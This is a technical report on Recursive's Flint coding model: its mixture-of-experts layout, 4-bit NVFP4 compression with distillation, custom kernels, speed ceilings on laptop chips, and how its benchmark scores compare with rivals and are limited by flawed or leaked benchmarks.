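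- with Flint's layout: 14 × 2,048 × 262,144 bytes = 7.5 GB, plus less than 0.04 GB for the sliding-window layers
- with full attention in all 49 layers: 49 × 2,048 × 262,144 bytes = 26.3 GB

Other recent models save memory in ways similar to Flint's. Featherless' *MiMo-V2-Flash* describes a much larger Xiaomi model whose 128-token attention window helps shrink the cache nearly sixfold, compared with about 3.5-fold for Flint. Ornith, a coding model based on Qwen 3.5, uses full attention in only 10 of its 40 layers, according to Hugging Face's *Ornith 1.0 35B MXFP4*. The other 30 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary however long the session gets.

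Flint still slows down in a long session. At a context of 131,072 tokens, the chip has to read about 3.8 GB of keys and values for each new token, on top of 1.25 GB of weights. This lowers the speed ceiling on an M4 Pro from 218 to about 54 tokens per second. With full attention in every layer, the ceiling would be 19. Storing the keys and values in fewer bits would raise it. A speed measured at the start of a session is therefore a poor guide to the speed three hours into an agent's work, and Recursive specifies that its figure of 125 tokens per second applies to short contexts.

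Based on the weights alone, Flint should be 10 to 16 times as fast as dense models with 25 to 40 billion parameters, but Recursive claims only "more than five times". This is partly because Recursive averages the speed over a session of 128,000 tokens, and a mixture of experts doesn't shrink the cache.

Recursive says Flint supports contexts of up to 512,000 tokens but recommends staying within 256,000. For Flint 1.1, Local Model Watch gives a limit of 262,144 tokens for the prompt and output combined, and warns that accuracy may vary with length. A full 512,000-token session would also need about 15 GB for the cache at 16 bits, too much to fit alongside the weights on a 32 GB laptop.

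### The search for the design

Recursive began with a design of 35 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. It wanted to activate fewer so the model would run faster on local hardware, and it had the Eureka Machine explore different "expert configurations and widths". The final design has 40 billion total parameters and 2.5 billion active.

These choices affect memory and speed separately:

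total ≈ parts every token uses + layers × experts per layer × size of an expert

active ≈ parts every token uses + layers × experts chosen × size of an expert

If Flint's routers selected eight experts instead of six, the active parameter count would rise by 47 × 2 × 3.2 million, or 0.3 billion, and the speed ceiling would fall from 218 to 195 tokens per second, but the weights would take up the same amount of memory. With 512 experts per layer instead of 256, Flint would take up nearly twice the memory but read hardly any more per token. Designers can also change the width of each expert, or widen the whole model, which enlarges almost every part of it.

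Recursive doesn't name its starting design, but Flint looks like a careful variation on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which matches it in size. Borrowing a layout would not contradict the claim that Recursive built Flint from scratch, since a layout contains no trained weights. Ornith, which is based on Qwen 3.5, has 256 routed experts and one shared expert per layer, as Flint does. According to Hugging Face, about 95% of Ornith's weights are in the routed experts, so each must have roughly 3.2 million parameters, the same as in Flint. But Ornith has 40 layers and uses eight routed experts in each, or 320 per token, while Flint uses 282 spread over more layers.

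Recursive picked the tested design with the best projected combination of speed and coding performance, which means it estimated how good the finished model would be without fully training every candidate. Speed is easy to estimate because a model with random weights runs about as fast as a trained one of the same shape, so an agent can time a candidate on a laptop within minutes. Coding skill is harder to estimate because it only appears after training. Developers usually train small versions or do short training runs, plot how the loss falls as they add computing, and extend the curve to full size. Two designs' curves can cross, so the design that looks best in the small tests may not be the best at full size.

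Recursive hasn't said whether it used this method. Its announcement also omits which and how many configurations the agents tested, how large the trial models were, and how the search weighed speed against skill. It gives no result for the starting design trained on Flint's data, so we can't tell whether the search found a much better model or one that was slightly faster and about as good. The new design differs modestly in its specifications, reading 17% less per token and taking up 14% more memory.

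### What fewer active parameters may cost

Flint does less computation per token than a dense model of the same size. Its experts can store knowledge, such as how a rarely used library works, but Flint can use an expert's knowledge on a token only if the router sends the token to that expert. This limit might matter most for hard steps in a program, because they may need many pieces of knowledge at once.

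Developers sometimes estimate the loss with the informal rule that a mixture of experts performs about as well as a dense model whose size is the square root of total times active parameters. This gives √(39.8 × 2.5), or about 10 billion, for Flint and √(35 × 3), or about 10.2 billion, for the starting design. If the rule holds, Recursive gained up to 20% in speed with almost no loss of skill, but Flint should also be far weaker than a dense model with 30 billion parameters.

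Recursive reports instead that Flint rivals dense models with 25 to 40 billion parameters at coding. Either the rule underestimates current models, or Flint's training raised its performance above the rule's estimate. The benchmark scores don't show which explanation is right, because the dense models were trained on different data with different methods. Finding out would require training a dense model and a mixture of experts on the same data with the same amount of computing. That is expensive, and Recursive has published no such comparison.

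Flint's speed can partly make up for doing less computation per token, because the model can reason in writing before it answers and use more tokens on a hard problem. Local Model Watch reports that the card for Flint 1.1 recommends allowing at least 32,768 tokens of output for difficult tasks, and warns that long reasoning can still reach the limit before the answer is complete. Generating that many tokens takes a little over four minutes at 125 tokens per second. A dense model of the same size would take 39 minutes at its maximum speed of 14 tokens per second.

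## How Flint was compressed and sped up after training

After Recursive trained Flint, the Eureka Machine searched for ways to store each of the model's weights in about 4 bits instead of 16, and wrote faster kernels to run the compressed model. Recursive uses this work as its main example of how the system's improvements build on one another.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values and storing a short code for that value instead of the full number. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, a format that can represent 3 and 4 but nothing in between stores 3.2 as 3, an error of −0.2. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so the rounding is coarse.

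Flint uses NVFP4, a format from Nvidia whose codes represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights in a language model are much closer to zero than 0.5 and would simply round to 0, so the software has to enlarge them first. It splits the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale:

restored weight = 4-bit value × scale of the block × scale of the whole grid of weights

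Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. To match it to the largest allowed value, 6, the software needs a combined scale of 0.12 ÷ 6 = 0.02. Four of the block's 16 weights then come out as follows:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Nearest allowed value | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.120 |
| −0.054 | −2.7 | −3 | −0.060 |
| 0.031 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| −0.004 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

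Small blocks limit the damage from an unusually large weight. If the first weight were 1.2 instead of 0.12, the scale would be 0.2, and the second weight would come back as −0.1 and the other two as 0. But the large weight would only make the 15 others in its block less accurate.

Each block's scale takes up 8 bits, or half a bit per weight, which brings the average to 4.5 bits. The scale for the whole grid adds almost nothing. Flint's size is then:

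39.8 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 22.4 GB

That is 72% less than the 79.6 GB it needs at 16 bits. Constantin cites a figure of 71% from a post by Socher on X. Keeping a few parts at higher precision could explain the small difference. For example, if Recursive kept 16-bit values in the table Flint uses to look up incoming tokens, the total would be about 22.8 GB, a 71% reduction.

LibertAI's *GLM-5.3-Flash · NVFP4* describes a much larger model that shrank by about as much, from 598.5 to 181 GiB, or 70%. Socher's 71% therefore mostly reflects the format. The Eureka Machine had more to decide about which parts of the model to compress and how to repair the damage. In LibertAI's model, the restored weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99665 to the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. That corresponds to a typical error of about 8% of the weights' size.

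### Why the output layer matters for speed

The output layer, which scores every possible next token, has about 2,000 weights for each of the 150,144 tokens in Flint's vocabulary, or about 300 million in total. The Eureka Machine compressed these weights to 4 bits each, which Recursive says goes against common practice.

Other developers' releases support that description. Decart's *Kimi K2.7 Code NVFP4* keeps the output layer, attention layers and shared experts at 16 bits, and notes that Nvidia's compressed version of an earlier Kimi model does the same. AtomicChat's *Ling 3.0 flash NVFP4* also compresses only the routed experts. Keeping the output layer at 16 bits makes sense because no later layer can correct its errors. It also uses little extra memory. In Flint, a 16-bit output layer would take up 0.6 GB instead of 0.17 GB, making the whole model only 2% larger.

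It would slow Flint down much more than that. The chip reads the entire output layer for every token, but it reads only a small part of the rest of the model. Flint's other 2.2 billion active parameters take up 1.24 GB at 4.5 bits. The output layer's share of the data read per token is therefore:

- at 16 bits: 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.24) = 33%
- at 4.5 bits: 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 1.24) = 12%

In a dense model of Flint's size with the same 16-bit output layer, the output layer's share would be under 3%, so compressing it would hardly be worth the risk. The usual recipe also suits servers, where each read of the output layer serves many users.

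The following figures are the maximum tokens per second on an M4 Pro, calculated as in the previous section by dividing memory bandwidth by the bytes read per token. They exclude the keys and values used in attention, which take up little space in a short session.

| Precision of Flint's weights | Size | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at 16 bits | 79.6 GB | 5.0 GB | 55 |
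| Only the routed experts in NVFP4 | about 25 GB | 3.7 GB | 74 |
| Everything except the output layer in NVFP4 | 22.8 GB | 1.84 GB | 149 |
| Everything in NVFP4 | 22.4 GB | 1.41 GB | 194 |

The recipe that Decart and AtomicChat use would shrink Flint almost as much as full compression, but it would leave the 1.6 billion weights that every token uses at 16 bits. Flint could then never reach the 125 tokens per second that Recursive advertises for this chip. Compressing everything but the output layer would allow that speed in principle, though the software would have to use 84% of the memory's bandwidth. Recursive's unusual choice is therefore well justified, as long as the model can recover the lost accuracy.

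### Training the compressed model to match the original

Developers can train a model a little more after rounding its weights so that it adjusts to the rounding errors. Recursive's baseline for this was quantization-aware training. In the usual version, the software keeps a precise copy of the weights, rounds them each time it runs the model, and uses the resulting loss to adjust the precise copy. A single adjustment is often too small to change a rounded weight, but adjustments in the same direction add up in the precise copy until the weight rounds to the next allowed value.

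The Eureka Machine added a stage of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The 16-bit Flint served as the teacher and the 4-bit Flint as the student:

1. The 4-bit model writes responses, and the software saves them.
2. The 16-bit model reads the saved responses and, at each point, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. Training adjusts the 4-bit model so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

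A common measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = sum over all tokens of *t* × ln(*t* ÷ *q*)

Here *t* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the 4-bit model's. Suppose that after "return total /" the teacher gives "count" a probability of 0.80, "len" 0.15 and everything else 0.05, while the 4-bit model gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If we treat "everything else" as one token, the distance is 0.107 − 0.043 − 0.035 = 0.029. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities. Recursive doesn't specify which measure it used.

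The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text alone. Ordinary training uses only the fact that "count" came next. With a teacher, the 4-bit model also learns that "len" was a reasonable alternative and that nearly all the other tokens were not.

Training on the model's own responses also helps Flint continue well after its own mistakes. When it works on a programmer's laptop, it continues from text it has already written, including any small mistakes. If it trained only on well-written text, it would rarely see those mistakes and might continue badly from them. When it trains on its own responses, the teacher's probabilities give it a target for what should follow the kind of text it tends to write.

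Recursive calls the stage "offline" because the 4-bit model generates its responses before training starts. Generating new ones throughout training would be slow, since a model produces text one token at a time. The drawback is that the saved responses come from an earlier version of the model, but this probably does little harm here because the training only has to repair rounding errors and should not change the model much.

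The responses also come from what Recursive calls a "self-discovered coreset". A coreset is a small selection of data that gives nearly the same result as the full set. Recursive doesn't explain in the announcement how the system chose the data or how much it chose.

The new stage nearly halved the number of training steps compared with Recursive's baseline, but it probably saved less computation than that because each step also runs the teacher. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as just running the model, so running the teacher adds about a third. Half as many steps would then take about two-thirds of the baseline's computation, plus the computation needed to write the responses. Recursive reports only the combined effect of the teacher, the saved responses and the coreset, so we can't tell which helped most.

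Distillation was already an established way to repair a compressed model. Two months before Flint's release, NVIDIA (2026) used quantization-aware distillation (QAD) to produce an NVFP4 version of its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model. The Eureka Machine contributed a particular version of the method.

Recursive reports that the repaired 4-bit model trails the original by no more than 0.7 points on its benchmarks. That is a small loss for a model less than a third of the size. It isn't clear whether 0.7 is the largest gap on any benchmark or the gap between the averages, which could hide a larger loss on a single benchmark. A gap this small is also hard to measure, because chance alone can easily move the score by a point on a benchmark of 100 tasks with five attempts at each.

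### Kernels for a model that reads very little

Compression reduces the data the chip has to read, but speed also depends on the kernels that read it. The Eureka Machine wrote specialized kernels for Apple's chips and Nvidia's RTX Spark. These kernels multiply by low-bit weights, run the experts, compute attention and process prompts.

A poor kernel can cancel the benefit of 4-bit weights. If it reads a block of codes, expands them to 16 bits, writes the result to memory and reads it back for the multiplication, it moves more data than if the weights had stayed at 16 bits. A good kernel avoids this by expanding the codes inside the chip, multiplying immediately and discarding the expanded weights.

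Prompts need different kernels because the chip handles many of their tokens at once, which makes arithmetic a larger part of the work. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) describes the RTX Spark as a "superchip" for Windows laptops, with a processor and a graphics chip that share up to 128 GB of memory. It can perform up to a quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. At that rate, the 5 billion operations for one token would take five millionths of a second, so arithmetic hardly limits how fast Flint writes. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would need at least half a second of arithmetic, and considerably more in practice.

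For Apple's M4 and M5 chips, the Eureka Machine also used Metal, Apple's interface for programming graphics chips, to write a "megakernel" that does all the work of generating one token in a single kernel. Normally the software starts a separate kernel for each operation, and the chip is partly idle while one kernel finishes and the next begins. If Flint needed ten kernels in each of its 49 layers, with a gap of three millionths of a second after each, the gaps would add about 1.5 milliseconds per token.

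A dense model of Flint's size needs at least 80 milliseconds per token on an M4 Pro, so the delay from the gaps would barely matter. Flint takes less than 8 milliseconds, and the gaps would take up almost a fifth of that. The megakernel and the compressed output layer are both worthwhile because Flint has few active parameters, which makes the main part of its work fast enough that smaller delays matter.

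A megakernel removes most of these gaps because the chip never stops between operations. It may also be able to start fetching the next layer's attention weights while it finishes the current layer. It can't fetch the routed experts early, because the router must first choose which six to use.

Other developers have made similar gains with custom kernels. In basecompute's tests on M3 and M4 Pro machines, its *BaseRT* program for running models on Apple's chips generated text up to 1.56 times as fast as the widely used llama.cpp. A project listed on HN Showcase provides a megakernel for the RTX 3090, an older Nvidia graphics card. Its developers report that the card barely beat a laptop chip without the megakernel and clearly beat it with the megakernel. So engineers already knew how to approach the problem the Eureka Machine was working on, though writing and testing kernels for several chips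 is slow, skilled work.

### Measured speeds and what they depend on

With these kernels, Flint generated more than 150 tokens per second on an RTX Spark with 64 GB of memory in Recursive's tests. Like the figure of 125 for the M4 Pro, this applies to short contexts. 杨 reported 131 tokens per second for the M4 Pro, which is 68% of the ceiling of 194. At the same efficiency, a version with a 16-bit output layer would run at about 100 tokens per second.

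Constantin reports that Nvidia attributes a 55% speed-up on the RTX Spark to the custom kernels, with no change to the model. If that figure applies to the same conditions as Recursive's 150 tokens per second, Flint would have run at about 97 without them.

These numbers allow a rough check on Recursive's claim that the improvements build on one another. Suppose the original design, with 3 billion active parameters, had a 16-bit output layer the same size as Flint's and all its other weights in NVFP4. It would read about 2.12 GB per token. The change of design lowers that to 1.84 GB, which makes the model 1.15 times as fast, and compressing the output layer adds a factor of 1.31. With Nvidia's factor of 1.55 for the kernels, the total is:

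1.15 × 1.31 × 1.55 = 2.3

That fits well with Recursive's claim that Flint runs up to twice as fast as comparable models. By this estimate, the kernels contributed the most to the speedup and the new design the least, so much of Flint's lead may not last. Other developers can compress an output layer or write better kernels without pretraining a new model.

Nvidia's own work shows how much software can change a speed comparison. Nvidia reports that its new NVFP4 versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B, with better kernels and other software changes, ran 2.6 times as fast on its DGX Spark desktop computer as the company Unsloth's earlier NVFP4 versions. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* reports that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning generated about 73 tokens per second on a 64 GB DGX Spark, and that a feature called DSpark raised this to between 105 and 109 on general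 tests and to 127 on coding problems. The original speed was less than half of Flint's on the RTX Spark. The machines and prompts differ from Recursive's, but the gap on code shrank from a factor of two to about a fifth within ten days of Flint's release.

HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026), a short Hungarian report on Nvidia's announcements in Berlin, gives a higher speed for Flint, 220 tokens per second, but doesn't name the machine. Reading 1.41 GB for each token at that rate would require a bandwidth of about 310 GB per second, which is more than the M4 Pro has but well within the reach of a powerful graphics card. Software can also get around the bandwidth limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, which produces more than one token per read of the weights. Without the test conditions, the figure can't be compared with Recursive's.

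### The versions that people download

Recursive's M4 Pro figure depends on rec, a program the company released for running Flint and has optimized for the M4 Pro, M5 Pro and M5 Max. Flint also works with more general programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, but Mac users shouldn't expect the megakernel's speed with those.

These programs commonly use a file format called GGUF. Local Model Watch describes three GGUF versions of Flint 1.1, which the developers of llama.cpp produced with an automatic conversion tool. One keeps all 16 bits of each weight, and the other two, Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, average about 8.5 and 4.7 bits per weight. None uses the NVFP4 format that Recursive tested.

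Q4_K_M stores the routed experts in about 4.5 bits but keeps smaller parts, such as attention and the shared experts, in Q8_0. This protects accuracy in the parts that every token uses, at a cost in speed. If the output layer is also in Q8_0, the chip has to read about 2.2 GB per token:

0.9 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 + 1.6 billion × 8.5 ÷ 8 = 0.5 + 1.7 = 2.2 GB

The maximum speed on an M4 Pro is then about 124 tokens per second, slightly below the speed Recursive measured with its own version, and actual speeds will be lower. The file is only about 1 GB larger than the NVFP4 model, so the difference isn't apparent from its size.

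Local Model Watch recommends a 32 GB graphics card such as the RTX 5090 for Q4_K_M and a 48 GB card for Q8_0. The Q8_0 file takes up about 42 GB before any working memory, which is too much for a typical laptop. Both recommendations are estimates based on file size, and long sessions can need more memory.

Flint 1.1 also appears to lose less accuracy at 4 bits than the first version. Recursive tested both on 200 coding tasks in each of six setups, which included the harnesses Claude Code, Cline and Codex. It simulated NVFP4 on the 16-bit model and averaged the share of tasks solved:

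| Version | 16 bits | Simulated NVFP4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 81.6% | 78.2% | 3.4 points |
| Flint 1.1 | 92.0% | 90.8% | 1.2 points |

The first version's loss of 3.4 points is much larger than the 0.7 that Recursive reported when it released that version. The new test covers more harnesses, and an agent may be more sensitive to rounding errors when its tools are unfamiliar. The simulation may also have left out the distillation stage, in which case it measured the loss before distillation reduced it.

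Compression to 4 bits lowered the original Flint's success rate by 3.4 points and Flint 1.1's by 1.2, but each percentage comes from 1,200 attempts, so chance could account for much of the difference. Flint 1.1 also failed less often before compression, so a similar proportional increase in failures adds fewer points. Compression increased its failures by 15%, from 8.0% to 9.2% of attempts, and the original's by 18%, from 18.4% to 21.8%. At 4 bits, Flint 1.1 is still clearly better than the original at 16 bits, succeeding in 90.8% of attempts on these tasks compared with 81.6%.

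## How well Flint writes code

Flint solved 89.7% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro v2, a test based on changes to real software projects, according to 杨. Recursive says Flint leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on agentic coding benchmarks, and rivals dense models with 25 to 40 billion. Flint is among the best coding models that fit on a laptop, but at least one rival of its size has higher scores on two of the same tests, and the strongest models score far higher than small ones on harder tests.

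### The six tests in Recursive's comparison

Recursive ranks Flint against its rivals by average score on six tests. The model works as an agent in three of them and writes a single response to a request in the other three.

SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the repair is graded with tests that the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair. Others already passed and should still pass, so they catch repairs that break something else. The agent must pass every test to solve a task.

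SWE-Bench Pro uses the same kind of grading for larger tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the original version, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Experts turned the projects' loose notes into a clear problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. Recursive used a later version, v2.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests a model on jobs done on a computer's command line, such as compiling a program or repairing a server's settings. A program then checks whether the job is done. LiveCodeBench v6 uses problems from programming contests. The model writes a whole program in one response, and the grader runs it on inputs the model hasn't seen.

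IFEval and IFBench measure how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as staying under a word limit or using a certain word three times, not how well it codes. IFBench uses less familiar instructions, because many models had become very good at the ones in IFEval. 杨 reports that Flint had the highest IFBench score in Recursive's comparison. A coding agent needs to follow instructions, but these two tests make up a third of Recursive's average, so six extra points on IFBench would raise that average by one point even if Flint coded no better.

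### How the test conditions affect the scores

The rules of a test can change a model's score a lot. Scale Labs first reported that GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and its leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with 41.8%. It capped the cost of some models' runs and stopped them after 50 turns, but gave other models up to 250 turns with no cost cap. An agent that needs 60 turns to fix a bug would fail under the 50-turn limit.

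Recursive allowed up to five hours per task, in which Flint could write more than 2 million tokens at its advertised laptop speed. In that time, an agent can try a repair, run the project's tests, and start again many times. A programmer who wants an answer within ten minutes will probably get a lower success rate on hard tasks.

Recursive turned off internet access for both SWE-Bench tests, since an agent could otherwise look up the real fix in a public project. It allowed access in Terminal-Bench, where agents may have to download software or read documentation, and counted a task as failed if the agent found the solution online. This rule works only if someone checks the agents' records carefully, because every undetected copied solution raises the score. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) comes with complete records of every trial behind that model's scores, so outsiders can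 check for copying. Recursive's announcement doesn't include such records.

Recursive ran its SWE-Bench tests of Flint with mini-swe-agent, a fairly simple harness. Many programmers will instead use Claude Code, Cline or another harness with different tools. Recursive did use the same settings for picking tokens that it recommends to users of Flint 1.1, so those settings shouldn't cause a gap between the benchmark and everyday use.

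Recursive averaged the attempts at each task, which is stricter than counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If Flint solves a task half the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). The average is the better guide for a programmer who usually asks only once.

Five attempts even out most of the random variation between runs, but the score still depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. For a score of 76.6% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.766 × 0.234 ÷ 500), or 1.9 percentage points. Another 500 tasks of the same kind could easily give 75% or 78%.

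### Rivals of the same size

Recursive compared Flint with other models on tests of coding, command-line work and instruction following. 杨 reports that Flint beat Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 and Poolside's Laguna, which run on similar hardware, on almost every test, and beat the dense models Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4 on some.

Flint had another close competitor. In August 2026, two months before Flint's release, Ornith (2026) introduced Ornith-1.5-35B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The table sets its scores, and those that Ornith gives for two dense models, beside the scores of Flint 1.1 from Local Model Watch:

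| Model | Active parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint 1.1 | 2.5 billion | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| Ornith-1.5-35B | 3 billion | 68.5% | 79.0% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 30 billion | 51.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 31 billion | 43.4% | 52.0% |

These figures support Recursive's claim about dense models. Flint 1.1 matches Meta's Muse Glimmer on SWE-Bench Verified and scores well above it on Terminal-Bench, while using less than a tenth as many parameters per token.

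The claim that Flint leads all mixture-of-experts models of its size is harder to defend. Ornith's published scores are 4 points higher than Flint 1.1's on Terminal-Bench and 2.4 points higher on SWE-Bench Verified, and Recursive says Flint 1.1 is better at agentic coding than the original Flint. Ornith may have used a different harness or different time limits, and either could account for gaps this small. Recursive's claim could still be true on SWE-Bench Pro v2.

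Flint 1.1 also scores surprisingly well against some very large models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Poolside lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, at 64.0%, half a point below Flint 1.1. But it lists Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, at 88.3%, which means Flint 1.1 fails about three times as many of the tasks as Kimi K3.

### An independent test of Flint

Few people outside Recursive have published systematic tests of Flint's coding. Developers who try it on only a handful of jobs may notice that it gets stuck or ignores instructions, but they can't tell whether it solves 75% or 85% of tasks.

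SvelteBench is a public test of how well models write website components with the Svelte framework. A 4-bit version of Flint scored 92.2% on it, ranking 81st out of 246 models. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest coding models available, scored 93.3%.

The two models are much less alike than these scores suggest. Most scores on the list are multiples of one-ninetieth, so SvelteBench probably grades 90 attempts per model. Flint would then have succeeded on 83 of them and Claude Opus 5.5 on 84. The test is also too easy to rank strong models, because 31 of them scored 100%. They include the older Claude Opus 4.6, which outscored Opus 5.5 even though few programmers would prefer it for a hard job.

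SvelteBench is more informative about small models. Four-bit versions of two dense models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, each scored 93.3%, which is also just one more successful attempt than Flint. Flint took about a minute per answer, compared with almost three minutes for Gemma and nine and a half for Qwen, which wrote three times as much text as Flint. If all three ran on the same computer, these results are good independent support for Recursive's main selling point, that Flint codes about as well as dense models of similar size and finishes sooner.

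Gemma 4 31B scored 100% when it ran on Google's servers, 6.7 points more than the compressed 4-bit version that ran locally. Some of that difference may come from luck or different settings rather than compression, but it is a reason to be cautious when comparing a compressed local model with models on their makers' servers.

### Tool calls and vague requests

To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format with the tool's name and its arguments, such as the path of the file to open. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist or gets an argument's name wrong, the harness can't carry out the request. Each harness has its own tools and formats, so a model trained mostly with one harness may make mistakes in another.

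Recursive's comparison of Flint 1.1 with the original also tests for this problem. It used six setups, each with one attempt at each of 200 tasks, covering the harnesses Pi, Claude Code, Cline and Codex, plus two versions of mini-swe-agent. In one of those versions, Recursive renamed the tools' arguments to catch a model that had memorized the usual names. Flint 1.1 solved between 91.0% and 93.5% of the tasks in every setup. That five-task range is small enough to be chance, so the choice of harness made little or no difference.

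Over the six setups, the original Flint averaged 10.4 points lower than version 1.1. On SWE-Bench Pro v2, where Recursive ran both versions with mini-swe-agent, the score rose only from 89.7% to 91.5%. The tasks may differ, but the contrast suggests that the original wrote code nearly as well and often struggled with unfamiliar harnesses. Programmers who use Flint with their own tools therefore have more to gain from version 1.1 than the main benchmark scores suggest.

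At most 0.4% of Flint 1.1's tool calls were impossible to carry out in any setup. An agent that makes 100 calls, each with a 0.4% chance of error, has about a one in three chance of making at least one bad call (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ = 0.33). A bad call usually does little harm, because the harness returns an error message and the model can try again.

Flint 1.1 has other limits that better tool use doesn't fix. It sometimes runs out of room for an answer after long reasoning. It also takes only text as input, so a programmer can't show it a screenshot of a web page that displays incorrectly. According to the model card, the code Flint writes may contain errors and needs testing.

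Recursive advises users to give Flint explicit instructions, but real requests to coding agents are usually less detailed than benchmark tasks. In *RealSWE*, Lee (2026) compared real requests with the task descriptions in SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user described the problem and added little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. When Lee rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by 6.4 points on average.

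In Lee's study, the missing details that mattered most were what the user wanted to happen and why. Steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. For example, a programmer who writes only that an averaging function crashes on empty lists leaves Flint to guess whether the function should return 0 or show a clear error message. Adding "return 0 instead" removes the guesswork. Lee's study came out before Flint, so it didn't measure how much Flint loses on vague requests, but Recursive's advice suggests that Flint may lose more than the strongest models do.

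### Flaws in the benchmarks

OpenAI helped create SWE-Bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Its engineers had examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which they chose because an earlier model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138. In one task, an agent could fix the bug and still fail because the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned.

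About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%. By that measure, Flint 1.1's score of 76.6% is about 7 points below the practical limit.

Scores can also overstate a model's ability because the tasks and their solutions are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all memorized parts of the benchmark. Given a short hint about a bug in the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 produced the exact change the project's developers had made. Flint 1.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, long after these fixes became public, so it may have trained on some of them. It may also have trained on some of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6. These are dated so that developers can test a model on contests held after its training data ends, but the newest are from 2025.

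OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then stopped recommending it in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

That audit covered the original version, while Recursive tested Flint on v2. A score of 91.5% would be hard to reach if nearly a third of the tasks still had serious flaws, so v2 probably repaired or removed many of the flawed tasks. Version 2 also seems easier. When Scale Labs introduced SWE-Bench Pro, top models solved more than 70% of SWE-Bench Verified but only about 23% of the new test. Flint 1.1 instead scored higher on Pro v2, with 91.5% against 76.6% on Verified. The reversal could come from clearer tasks or from training on similar ones. Either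 way, Flint's 91.5% on v2 is not directly comparable with the 80.3% that much larger models reached on the original.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, which unstated details its tests require, and what the developers did to check for leaked solutions. Recursive describes its harnesses, time limits and attempts in fair detail, but it doesn't report a check for leaked solutions. That check would be especially useful for Flint because its training data is so recent.

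### Harder tests and the strongest models

Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain a project. For example, it might duplicate an existing function or ignore the project's rules for handling errors. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) collected such requirements from real code reviews and turned them into extra tests. Of 644 repairs that fixed the original problem, 221 (34%) broke at least one of the reviewers' requirements. If the same share of Flint 1.1's successful repairs on SWE-Bench Pro v2 had such faults, its score would fall from 91.5% to about 60%.

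The company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around this difference. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks graded on correctness, thoroughness and design to measure whether a maintainer would accept the change. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, however good the rest is. At the launch in October 2026, even Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%.

FrontierCode 2.0 separates models that look nearly equal on easier tests. The following table combines its results, some of them from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), with those from SvelteBench:

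| Model | SvelteBench | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.6% | 27.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| Inkling-Small | 92.8% | 3.2% |
| Beam 1.0 | 100% | 2.9% |

Flint scored 92.2% on SvelteBench, but a high score there is little evidence of skill on difficult work. Inkling-Small, an open-weight model with 276 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as Flint, scored only half a point below Claude Opus 5.5 on SvelteBench. On FrontierCode 2.0, it got a fourteenth of Opus 5.5's score.

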